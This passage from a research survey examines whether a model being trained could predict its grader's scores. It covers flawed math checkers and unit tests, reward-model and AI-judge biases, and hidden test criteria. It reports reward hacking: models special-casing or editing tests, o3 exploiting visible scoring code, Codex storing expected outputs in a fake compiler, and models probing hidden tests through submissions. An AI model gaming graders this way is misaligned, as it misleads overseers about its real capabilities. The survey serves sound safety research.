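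Even if a model caught 95% of its passing answers, some would still reach training. If it normally passes 35% of the time, the passes it misses make up 1.75% of its rollouts, and about 13% of groups of eight contain at least one. The newest models in these coding studies date from around the end of 2025, so current models may forecast better, but they would have to improve a great deal to select individual answers reliably.

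### Errors in mathematics checkers

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that whether a check tends to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones depends on what it tests and who built it. Checkers that apply fixed rules to mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. In one study they cite, such a checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a standard mathematics benchmark and accepted no wrong ones. A model could reliably fail that check by giving a wrong number, but could not pass as reliably by giving the right one.

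Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured these errors on data that developers use for reinforcement learning. They generated answers to questions from four training sets and compared the verdicts of three popular checkers with those of GPT-4o, which they had validated against human judgements. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. They accepted a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solved harder problems whose answers are more difficult to compare. This share can therefore fall as a model improves.

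An average acceptance rate also doesn't show how predictable the individual verdicts are. A fixed-rule checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote known correct answers without changing their meaning, then ran them through four widely used checkers, which had acceptance rates from 53.8% to 95.2%. For one checker, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop at the end of an expression could get it rejected.

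A model that knew this checker's rules could be nearly certain whether an answer would pass, instead of estimating a 0.8 chance. Knowing which software the developer used would not be enough, because Xin found that two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten answers. These rewrites were artificial, so the rates don't show how often a real model's answers would run into each problem.

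One of the four checkers also passed some wrong answers in a regular pattern. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it rejected answers that were off by one when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted them when it was 10,000 or more. A model that answered 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000 would have earned the full reward.

A model can adapt to regular errors like these without forecasting them, so adapting is not evidence of foresight. In an experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the checker rejected every answer written in English. Through trial and reward, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

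How consistently a checker makes an error also matters. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". Training drove the model's real accuracy down to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it because its advantage was too small. To predict which errors training will amplify, a model would have to know both that an error exists and how often the checker rewards it.

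### Errors in tests for code

Unit tests can accept a faulty program because they check too little, or reject a correct one because they demand details the task never mentioned. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The company chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

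In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced a particular implementation. One task asked for a tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. A correct solution with a different function name would crash the tests. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description had not requested. For example, one task's tests covered three bugs, only one of which was in the description. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

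The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones o3 often failed. It amounts to 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. The audit doesn't show how many of the 362 unaudited problems have flaws.

OpenAI then audited all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement, and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, also from 2026. An automated pipeline with a final human check judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate review by software engineers put the figure at 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too lenient rather than too strict. The pipeline found tests that would let incomplete work pass in 4.1% of tasks, and the engineers found them in 9.4%.

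A model can sometimes pass a broken task. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have done so because the tests were weak, or because it guessed or remembered what an undisclosed test required.

The audit also bears on the results of Kaddour and colleagues, who used SWE-bench Pro tasks. Tests that rejected correct patches may explain some of the models' apparent overconfidence, but they can't explain all of it. Even if 30% of the tasks had been broken and every one of them had turned a correct patch into a failure, the three models' true success rates would have been at most 65%, 52% and 57%, still below their average forecasts of 73%, 77% and 61%. Wrong verdicts would also make the models' discrimination look worse than it was.

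Both benchmarks are evaluation sets, so the audits don't measure the error rate of any developer's training rewards. They also count flawed tasks rather than rejected answers, and a flawed test may reject every correct solution or only a few. Developers can also filter their training tasks. For example, *DAPO*'s method discards groups of answers that are all marked wrong, so it would drop a task whose tests rejected everything.

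The audits show that careful screening misses many faults. Three experts had reviewed each candidate problem for SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI released it. Training sets built from the same kind of public code changes may well have similar faults. There is some direct evidence of false passes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of R2E-Gym, a public set of coding environments, in which an automated attacker got a known-incorrect patch past the tests on at least 25% of tasks.

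In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) tested how weak checks affect training by training copies of a small model on 250 short Python tasks. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the two sets of runs ended only 0.2 points apart.

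Before training began, Zhang predicted which tasks would produce false passes. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false passes that training later rewarded. The model was already writing these faulty programs before training, and their share did not grow over 400 steps. Outsiders can therefore predict this kind of checker error with little compute if they have a second, stricter set of tests. A model in training normally wouldn't have that second set, so it would have to judge for itself how weak the original tests are.

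Stricter tests are not perfect either. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger set and found that only about 48% were verifiably wrong. In an exploratory follow-up, two frontier models were only weakly able to recognise their own false passes. A model that misses its own errors can still predict the verdict correctly, because it expects its faulty program to pass and the weak tests do pass it. On a task like the `get_annotation` one, it could instead be right about its program and wrong about the reward.

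## Can a model predict the scores of a reward model or an AI judge?

An automatic checker applies a fixed rule, and a model that learned the rule could predict the checker's verdicts, including its mistakes. A reward model applies a rule that nobody wrote down and that can include unintended quirks. An AI judge does have written criteria, but it has to interpret them, and it can grade the same answer differently on different runs.

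### How a reward model learns to score

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, changed so that it outputs a number instead of text. The training data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer a rater preferred. As Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, the standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

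chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(B's score − A's score))

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The formula puts the chance that a rater prefers A at 73%. Training penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores slightly. If the rater chose B, the penalty is 1.31, and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction about 2.7 times as hard.

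This formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would fit the rater's choice equally well. Adding a constant to all of the reward model's scores for a given prompt therefore doesn't change the fit. GRPO cancels that constant, so a model forecasting its GRPO advantages needs to predict only the gaps between the scores of its own answers.

### Small gaps, full-sized advantages

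Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gaps as well. The table compares two groups of four answers.

| Scores | Advantages | Chance that a rater prefers the top answer to the bottom one |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | 95% |
| 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.03 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | 50.7% |

(This ignores a small constant that training software adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The reward model's scores imply that the answers in the second group are almost equally likely to be preferred, yet training reinforces the higher-scoring answer as if it were far better.

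A small quirk in the reward model can therefore change which answers training reinforces. Suppose the second answer in the close group had scored 2.04 instead of 2.01, perhaps because it contained a phrase that the reward model scores slightly higher. Its advantage would rise from −0.45 to +1.18. The third answer's advantage would fall from +0.45 to −0.17, although its own score hadn't changed.

A model that knew roughly what raters like could pick out the best answer in the first group but probably not in the second. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models and AI judges track human ratings less well when the answers are of similar quality. Knowing roughly what raters like is therefore least useful for predicting the reward in the groups where normalization magnifies score gaps the most.

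### How an AI judge reaches a grade

*RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) used a fairly typical judge. The judge received the question, any reference answer from the dataset and a rubric with six criteria: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, instruction following and formatting. It wrote a justification and then graded the answer "great", "ok" or "bad". A "great" required the top level on all six criteria. A "bad" on any one of them made the whole answer "bad", so a correct answer could get the lowest grade for including a sentence the question didn't call for.

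An AI judge that samples its output can judge the same input differently each time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges were 86% consistent with themselves across repeated trials at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's usual randomness in place. Different judges agreed only 76% of the time, so predicting the wrong judge's scores may be a bigger problem than noise.

Noise in the judge's scores limits how accurately a model can forecast the score of an individual answer. Suppose a model writes eight equally good answers, and the judge passes each with a probability of 90%. In 57% of such groups, at least one answer passes and at least one fails, so the judge's randomness alone produces an update. If exactly one answer fails, its advantage is −2.65, and no knowledge of the judge would help predict which one it will be. These errors mostly cancel over thousands of groups,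 so noise is less of an obstacle to forecasting how training changes a habit.

Developers can reduce noise by averaging repeated scores. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), each judge scored every response three times from 0 to 100, and the researchers took the mean. Averaging three independent scores cuts the standard deviation of the noise by about 42%, but it doesn't reduce errors the judge makes every time.

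Judges that compare two answers side by side can be swayed by the order of the answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four families of open-weight models, showing every pair in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict for 55.4% of pairs. Simple random noise would not reverse more than half, so the judges must have been responding to position. They picked the first answer 77.8% of the time. A model in training has no way of knowing where its answer will appear, so it can't predict whether this bias will help or hurt it. The problem doesn't arise when a judge grades each answer alone.

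### Biases a model could use

Some quirks of real graders are regular enough to help predict their scores. These quirks differ from the 52 biases used in an experiment on untried strategies, which researchers invented.

Length is the best-known bias in reward models, but it may not help much in predicting their scores. According to research summarised in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models give higher scores to longer answers when the extra words carry information, but the effect flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens, and most answers to hard questions are longer than that. The same summary reports that stating a higher numerical confidence raises the score of an otherwise identical answer, and that some reward models score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one.

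Flattery has large effects on reward models, but they vary widely between models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where they normally preferred the right answer, and measured how often a user's suggestion of a wrong answer made them prefer it instead. The rate ranged from 25.2% to 86.9% on multiple-choice school mathematics, and from 11.7% to 58.4% on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions.

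Even knowing a grader's developer would not be enough to predict how often it gives way. Two of the five came from Skywork and had about 8 billion parameters each, but one was built on Qwen and the other on Llama. The Qwen version gave way about half as often on mathematics (25.2% against 51.0%) but more often on PlausibleQA (19.5% against 11.7%). A model that had learned only that graders reward agreement would often mispredict which of its answers would score highest.

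*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a test closer to what happens in training. For each prompt containing a misconception, the researchers sampled 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, then compared the average rewards. The answers that agreed had a higher average reward on a significant portion of the prompts, but not all. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the prompt as well as the reward model.

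Reading the grader's official criteria would not reveal such a bias either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had the Gemma model choose between answers under the guidance of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, and fitted a reward model to those choices. The reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight. A model that predicted its rewards from the constitution would have wrongly predicted a penalty for sycophancy. The researchers could prevent this by forbidding positive weights on undesirable traits, so a forecaster would also need to know whether the developer had done that.

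### A judge's preference for its own kind

AI judges also tend to favour text from related models. Awuni and colleagues estimate that a judge gives a model from its own family 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families do, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families. *CAREBench* (2026) found a modest leniency of the same kind in 7,489 decisions by newer judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4). But in *Play Favorites* (2025), only some judges favoured their own answers. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, older Claude models barely did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

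The preference can also pass through training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favoured models trained on output from a model related to the judge. The average excess was 19.3% when the model that wrote the data was derived from the judge and the researchers reused the same instructions, and 8.9% when the two models only belonged to the same series.

These figures are of limited use for predicting advantages. All the answers in a GRPO group come from the same model, so a judge's bonus for its own model family raises every score by about the same amount and cancels out. Knowing about the bonus could help only if some of the model's answers sound more like the judge than others.

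Awuni and colleagues measured how probable each answer was according to the judge's own next-token predictions. Judges gave more support to more predictable text, and accounting for this shrank the family effect by 61%. If the same holds among answers from a single model, the most predictable one would have an edge, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does because it compared answers from different families.

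### How much graders agree with one another

A model that has never seen its grader could try to predict the scores from what it knows about graders in general, but this works only to the extent that graders agree. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how reward models ranked possible answers to the question of what single thing, person or concept is the greatest ever. The average correlation (Kendall's tau) between two reward models' rankings was 0.55, which means that, ignoring ties, they put about 77.5% of pairs of answers in the same order. The average correlation between reward models' rankings and human rankings was 0.29, or about 64.5% of pairs.

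If scores are normally distributed, the same 77.5% is also the chance of predicting the sign of an advantage correctly. A model that predicted its grader as well as one reward model predicts another would then get the sign wrong for nearly two answers in every group of eight, on average. It would probably do worse in practice, because eight attempts by one model at the same question differ less than "love" and "freedom" do.

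*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) compares three reward models on sets of answers that more closely resemble a GRPO group. A Qwen3 model wrote ten answers to each prompt, and each reward model ranked them. The rankings differed, and UltraRM-13B disagreed with one Skywork reward model about 10% more than with another.

Reward models can disagree much more on contested pairs of answers. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) selected pairs because reward models disagreed about them. The best of the ten reward models matched the reference verdict 91.6% of the time and the worst 24.9%, though both belong to the Skywork-Reward series. This selection exaggerates how often reward models disagree in ordinary use, but GRPO magnifies small score differences within a group of answers, and groups with close scores may contain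 many such pairs.

Average scores are far easier to predict than individual ones. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) had two recent judges, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8-Flash, score 2,070 attempts by AI agents. The judges' average scores for each agent setup had correlations between 0.95 and 0.99, even though one judge was consistently harsher on some measures. Averaging stops helping when the models being compared are close in quality. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark, the judge's noise was small compared with the difference between strong and weak models, but about as large as the gap between models next to each other in the ranking. A model can probably learn that good work scores well on average, but to withhold particular answers, it would have to rank answers of similar quality.

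### Experiments on forecasting a grade

Ashley and colleagues come closest to testing the forecast directly. They asked eleven models, with 0.9 to 120 billion parameters, to predict the judge's grade for each answer before writing it. The questions covered medicine, factual trivia, competition mathematics, scientific programming and university exams. The models did not see the rubric, as can also happen in training.

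Reasoning models were often better than the others at predicting their own grades. The smaller models typically did no better than guessing. Giving the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 a "report card" listing its most common grade on each dataset raised its accuracy by 55 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning the same model on its past grades raised accuracy by 52 points.

These gains need not reflect any understanding of the judge. On the mathematics questions, the small Llama's report card showed that most of its answers had been "bad", and its accuracy rose by 91 points. It could have achieved this gain by predicting "bad" every time. The models also made their forecasts before writing anything, so the forecasts couldn't distinguish between different answers to the same question.

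A study of reward models by Hasanaliyev and colleagues has the same limit. They sampled 32 answers per prompt from each of five language models and trained a linear predictor to estimate the average reward from the prompt alone. For one reward model, it explained between 46% and 59% of the variation across prompts. But GRPO subtracts each prompt's average, so predicting it doesn't show which answers would be reinforced. The predictor also used a separate, much smaller network to process the prompt, so its success is weak evidence about whether the five models could predict their own rewards.

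Testing both the judge and the model makes it possible to forecast the direction of training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that sometimes accept empty answers as correct. For each of 14 kinds of empty answer, they multiplied how often the judge accepted it by how often the model wrote it. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of their 36 main training runs, and in all 12 the kind with the highest product was the first to increase rapidly. Choosing the kind the judge accepted most often would have been correct in 6 of those runs, and choosing the kind the model wrote most often in 2.

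The researchers had to plant the empty answers through fine-tuning, because the original model almost never wrote them. They also needed 471 test questions for the judge and 4,000 samples from the model to measure the two quantities, which a model in training would have to know without measuring. The forecast also soon stopped being accurate. In several runs, another kind of empty answer took over later. It had started with a lower product, but the judge accepted it more often. By then the first kind filled most of each group and had raised the average it was compared against.

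### Does sharing a base model help?

A policy, the model that reinforcement learning is updating, is often built from the same pretrained network as its reward model or judge. It might therefore share the grader's preferences and be able to predict the grader's scores from its own preferences.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The effect was medium-sized (a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43) and appeared even when the same developer had used the same preference data for both. The original language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to words.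 A policy built on Llama could therefore use its own predictions as a hint of what a Llama-based reward model favours.

Knowing the base model helps only to a limited extent, though. It accounted for about 27% of the variance in how differently the reward models ranked words. Preference training also weakens the base model's influence. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed, and it took roughly 100,000 or more preference pairs to offset it. In another pair of reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the original network, a striking gap remained after more than 630,000 pairs.

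Reward models trained from the same base model can also score the same answer differently. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten that were trained from the same small Gemma model on the same data. The variance of their scores for each answer averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of around 2 points. Part of that spread may be a constant shift in a reward model's scores for all answers to a prompt, which GRPO would remove. Any remainder comes from random differences in training that a policy could not predict from the base model.

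One result from Ashley and colleagues counts more directly against the argument. Their judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was also one of the eleven models making forecasts, so it was predicting its own verdicts. On the trivia questions, the report card raised its accuracy by 67 points, which means that its accuracy without the report card was at most 33%, about what random guessing among three grades would achieve. The judge graded most of Llama 3.3 70B's trivia answers "great", but the model failed to predict this even though it shared every parameter with the judge.

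This was a hard version of the task. The model had to make its forecast in a single word before it had an answer, and it didn't see the rubric or the ten competing answers that the judge saw. A model that drafted an answer in its reasoning and then applied the judge's rubric to the draft would be much better placed to predict the judgment. In DeepSeek-V4's training, the policy is its own judge, so a model with the judge's full instructions could in effect run the judge in advance. Its accuracy would then depend mainly on how consistently it judges the same answer. However, it would have to do this explicitly in its reasoning, where anyone reading could see it.

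No published study appears to measure how well a policy can predict the scores of the reward model that is training it. A researcher could test this by sampling eight answers to a prompt, asking the policy to rank them, and counting how often it gets the sign of an answer's advantage right. The test should also include a crude rule, such as always predicting that the longest answer will score highest, because a policy that did no better than the rule would give little evidence that it had learned what its grader rewards.

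## What can a model infer when the grading criteria are hidden?

A model can predict a judge's scores more easily if it has seen the rubric, but developers often leave the rubric, tests or scoring program out of the prompt. A hidden criterion is a condition that affects the reward but the model can't see. How much a model can infer about a hidden criterion depends on what the developer has hidden.

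In the hardest case, the developer hides the rule itself. For example, Prime Intellect asked for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded the word "midnight". Nothing in the request pointed to that word, and thousands of other rules would have been just as plausible.

A developer can also state the rule and hide only the cases that check it. For example, a programming task might include a full specification and a few sample tests but hide the other tests. The model doesn't have to guess what the hidden tests contain, because a program that meets the specification should pass any fair test.

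A partly disclosed rubric lets the model predict part of its score. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for accuracy and 4 for a warning about side effects, and the model is shown only the first criterion. It would predict that an accurate answer without a warning beats an inaccurate answer with one, but the accurate answer would score 3 and the inaccurate one 4.

A model may also not know whether anything will grade its answer. A request to fix a bug can look the same whether it comes from a user, an evaluation or a training run.

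### Choosing between two possible graders

Suppose a programming task includes three visible tests, and the model considers two possible graders. One runs only the visible tests, and the other also runs hidden ones. The model initially gives each a probability of 1/2. It then reads an instruction that the program must work on inputs beyond the examples. If that instruction is twice as likely to appear with hidden tests as without them, the odds of hidden tests move from 1:1 to 2:1, and their probability rises to 2/3.

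The model could special-case the visible tests by writing a program that recognises their inputs and returns the expected outputs. This earns 1 if only the visible tests run and 0 if the hidden tests run too, so its expected reward is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0, or about 0.33. An honest solution that works half the time has an expected reward of 0.5 under either grader, so it is the better choice.

| Probability of hidden tests | Special-casing | Honest solution | Finding out first, then choosing |
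|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4/5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The bottom row applies if the model finds a second, independent cue of the same strength. If both cues come from the same boilerplate text, the second adds no evidence, so the probability should stay at 2/3.

The last column gives the expected reward if the model could find out which grader was in use before choosing. At a probability of 2/3, knowing this raises the expected reward by about 0.17. If the honest solution worked 90% of the time, the gain would be only 0.03. Knowing the grader therefore helps most on tasks that the model finds hard but can sometimes solve.

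Real training uses one grader or the other, so the special-cased programs would never average 0.33. In a group with four special-cased programs and four honest attempts, two of which work, each special-cased program has an advantage of +0.58 if only the visible tests run and −0.58 if the hidden tests also run. A model that assumed there were hidden tests would have a one-in-three chance of getting the sign wrong, and if it did, it would be wrong in every group scored by that grader. This error doesn't cancel out over many groups, unlike an AI judge's random errors.

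If the model doubts that its answer will be graded, the honest solution is still the better choice, but by a smaller margin. An 80% chance that nothing will score the answer shrinks the honest solution's lead from 0.17 to 0.03, so the model has less reason to spend effort working out the grader's criteria.

### Clues in the task and its files

The wording of a task and the files that come with it are the most direct sources of information. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave eight models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. One task asked for a function that counts certain integers in a range. The correct result for one input was 2, but the researchers changed the test to expect 3. A correct program would fail the changed test, so they counted every pass as cheating.

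The models could read and edit the tests but were instructed not to edit them. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks, but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems.

Small changes to the prompt's wording had large effects. On LiveCodeBench tasks with two directly conflicting tests, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% under one prompt and 1% under the strictest, which told the model to stop and report any flawed test. The strictest prompt lowered o3's rate from above 85% to 33%. Both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when the only change was removing the instruction to pass all the tests.

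A special-cased program would have passed these tests under every prompt, so the models that cheated less were not predicting the tests any better. They may have followed clearer instructions, and they may also have inferred that something besides the tests would judge their work, such as a person reading the code. The pass rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

Files can reveal the grader itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks. It did so more than 43 times as often on another set, where it could see the entire scoring function. METR suggests that seeing the function made it easier to bypass and put the idea in the model's context. But the second set was also harder and used different software to run the model, so visibility may not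 explain the whole difference.

A model can use tools to find the answers even when the grading criteria stay hidden. NIST, the US standards agency, describes coding agents that searched a project's version history and found information about later states of the code. It also cites models that looked up answers to benchmark questions online. If the grader checks for an exact match, a model that has the answer key can predict the verdict without knowing anything else about the grader.

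A model can also infer something that isn't there. On one METR task, o3 often assumed that the answers to a set of programming problems were available and wrote code to read them, but they weren't. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit. If so, o3 was relying on what had been true of earlier tasks instead of checking this one.

### Feedback during an attempt

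Some tasks let a model run tests or submit several times before the attempt ends, which gives it evidence about the grader. If a program that follows the specification keeps failing, the tests probably require something else. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on unaltered SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on tasks with conflicting tests from 33% to 38%. The cheating rate may have risen because the models learned what the tests required, or because they became more willing to cheat after failing.

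A numerical score is harder to interpret than an error message that names the failed test. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) put a model's previous answers and their scores into its context and asked it to try again. The answers improved as more scored answers were added, and the researchers concluded that language models can do a form of reinforcement learning without changing their weights.

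Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether the scores caused the improvement. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B its earlier attempts with true scores, reversed scores, random scores or no scores. The model improved by similar amounts in all four conditions. It did slightly worse with reversed scores on two coding benchmarks, so it did take some account of the scores.

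The researchers then showed six models a fixed set of five attempts per task and changed only the scores. Of 360 combinations of model and task, 147 improved on answers written without any earlier attempts. The true scores led to better results than both the reversed and the random scores in only 14 of those 147. This count may understate the effect of the scores, because ties counted against the true ones. Ties were probably common, since without them the true scores would have come first in about a third of cases by chance.

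Another test measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B reproduced an attempt it had seen. Showing the model its lowest-scoring attempt without any scores raised that attempt's frequency from 0.7% to 3.1%. Adding the true scores lowered it to 2.5%, which was still higher than if the model had never seen the attempt. The scores also raised the frequency of the highest-scoring attempt from 1.8% to 3.0%.

These results are evidence against assuming that a model will work out a hidden rule just because it can see its scores. However, the models were small or mid-sized, and the researchers measured what the models wrote next without asking them to state the rule. A larger model that reasoned about the scores at length might do better.

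### What survives from earlier training

In ordinary reinforcement learning, each rollout starts from a prompt with no record of earlier attempts or their scores. Anything the model learned from those scores is stored only in its weights.

Those changes can make special-casing a habit without enabling the model to explain that the grader runs only visible tests. As METR points out, a model gets no reward for its score on an evaluation after training, so cheating there is evidence of what earlier training reinforced.

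Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for traces of past training inside a model. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 300 conversations in which an assistant tries to guess a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, from feedback of +1 or −1. The script determined when the assistant found the criterion, so the conversations don't measure how often a real model would succeed. The researchers compared Qwen3-8B's activations before and after the point where a paragraph met the criterion, and found a direction that seemed to track whether things were going well. It separated text before that point from text after it with an AUROC above 0.95 on criteria they hadn't used to find it.

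They then trained 50 copies of the model to choose a particular word from a list, using direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred word had the highest internal value in 21% of trials before training, about what chance would produce, and in 36.2% afterwards. Its value also rose in ordinary sentences, by about 25 times as much as that of the other words.

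Past training can therefore leave a model with an internal signal that a behaviour is promising, even when the prompt contains no scores. The signal was far from complete, because another word still had the highest value in most trials. A model might be unable to describe the signal or to tell whether it came from a grader that will score it again.

Training may also create broader habits. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that one model reasoned more about the evaluation at later stages of its reinforcement learning. Expecting tasks in general to have graders could help a model interpret new cues, or lead to mistakes like o3's search for answers that didn't exist.

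### When only some of the criteria are visible

Hidden tests can show what kind of program a model has written, but not necessarily what it expected the grader to do. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The agents saw the full specification and a set of tests that checked features one at a time. The hidden tests checked the same features in combination and added no new requirements.

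Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of the programs failed hidden ones. The 90th percentile of the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Size explained only part of the variation (R² = 0.21).

In the most extreme case, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote a "compiler" that compiled nothing and instead stored the expected outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. If a grader used only one of the two sets, the table would have the higher expected score only when the chance of hidden tests was below about 51%.

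A separate search program chose which version to keep by its visible score, so this doesn't mean that Codex assigned a low probability to hidden tests. The specification also required the finished software to handle complex combinations of features, which was a fairly strong cue about what a hidden test would check.

Most of the gaps had more ordinary causes. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had built each feature separately and the features couldn't share information. The agent may have correctly predicted that a hidden test would combine features but failed to write a program that could pass it. Adding tests of combined features to the visible set reduced the average gap on the database task from 35 to 9 percentage points but increased the gap on the compiler task by 25 points.

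Researchers disagree about how to count such failures. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the gap. *EvilGenie* (2025) treats a program that passes the visible tests and fails a hidden one as potential reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that this pattern isn't enough by itself, and looks for values copied from the visible tests or for hard-coded results, which are better evidence of special-casing. To find out whether the model expected hidden tests, researchers would still have to ask it for a forecast before showing it the result.

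Rubrics create a similar problem when they leave out qualities that matter. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a trained model improved on the listed criteria but got worse on unlisted qualities such as conciseness. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that a judge using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. If both figures cover the same prompts, judgments with and without the rubric disagreed on at least 64% of them.

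A model would have predicted its reward better here from a crude guess about rubrics than from overall quality, which would often have misled it. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including particular statements, and the trained model met 42.5% of those criteria, up from 27.6%, by writing longer answers with more claims. A model could exploit this pattern without knowing which statements the rubric listed.

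Developers can make the visible criteria less informative by changing which ones count. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method from *Rubric Dropout* (2026) that randomly drops some of the criteria at every training step. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, and one answer meets two of them while another meets the other three. If the method drops two criteria at random, the first answer scores higher than the second in 3 out of 10 cases. Even a model that had memorised the whole rubric would mispredict the sign of some advantages. It could still predict that the second answer would do better on average, so random dropping is a weaker obstacle to forecasting which habits training will strengthen.

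### Does hiding the criteria prevent guessing?

The best evidence that hiding tests reduces cheating comes from Zhong and colleagues, who found that the cheating rate fell to nearly zero when they hid the contradictory tests. This was partly because a model has almost no chance of guessing that a test expects 3 when the correct answer is 2. The result therefore shows that hiding the tests removed information the models needed to cheat, but not that they stopped trying to guess. Most of the few programs that still passed seemed to accept a wider range of behaviour in case of unexpected tests.

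Hiding the tests also lowered performance on the unaltered tasks, because an honest programmer often learns from tests what the software should do. Letting the models read the tests but not edit them restored that performance, though the models could still special-case the tests.

More recent evidence suggests that hiding the grading criteria can also lead models to try to discover them. In an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model had used intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports reward hacking in software tasks that included reasoning about hidden tests when choosing a final program. Neither source compares the same tasks with hidden and visible tests, so hiding the tests may not have caused this effort.

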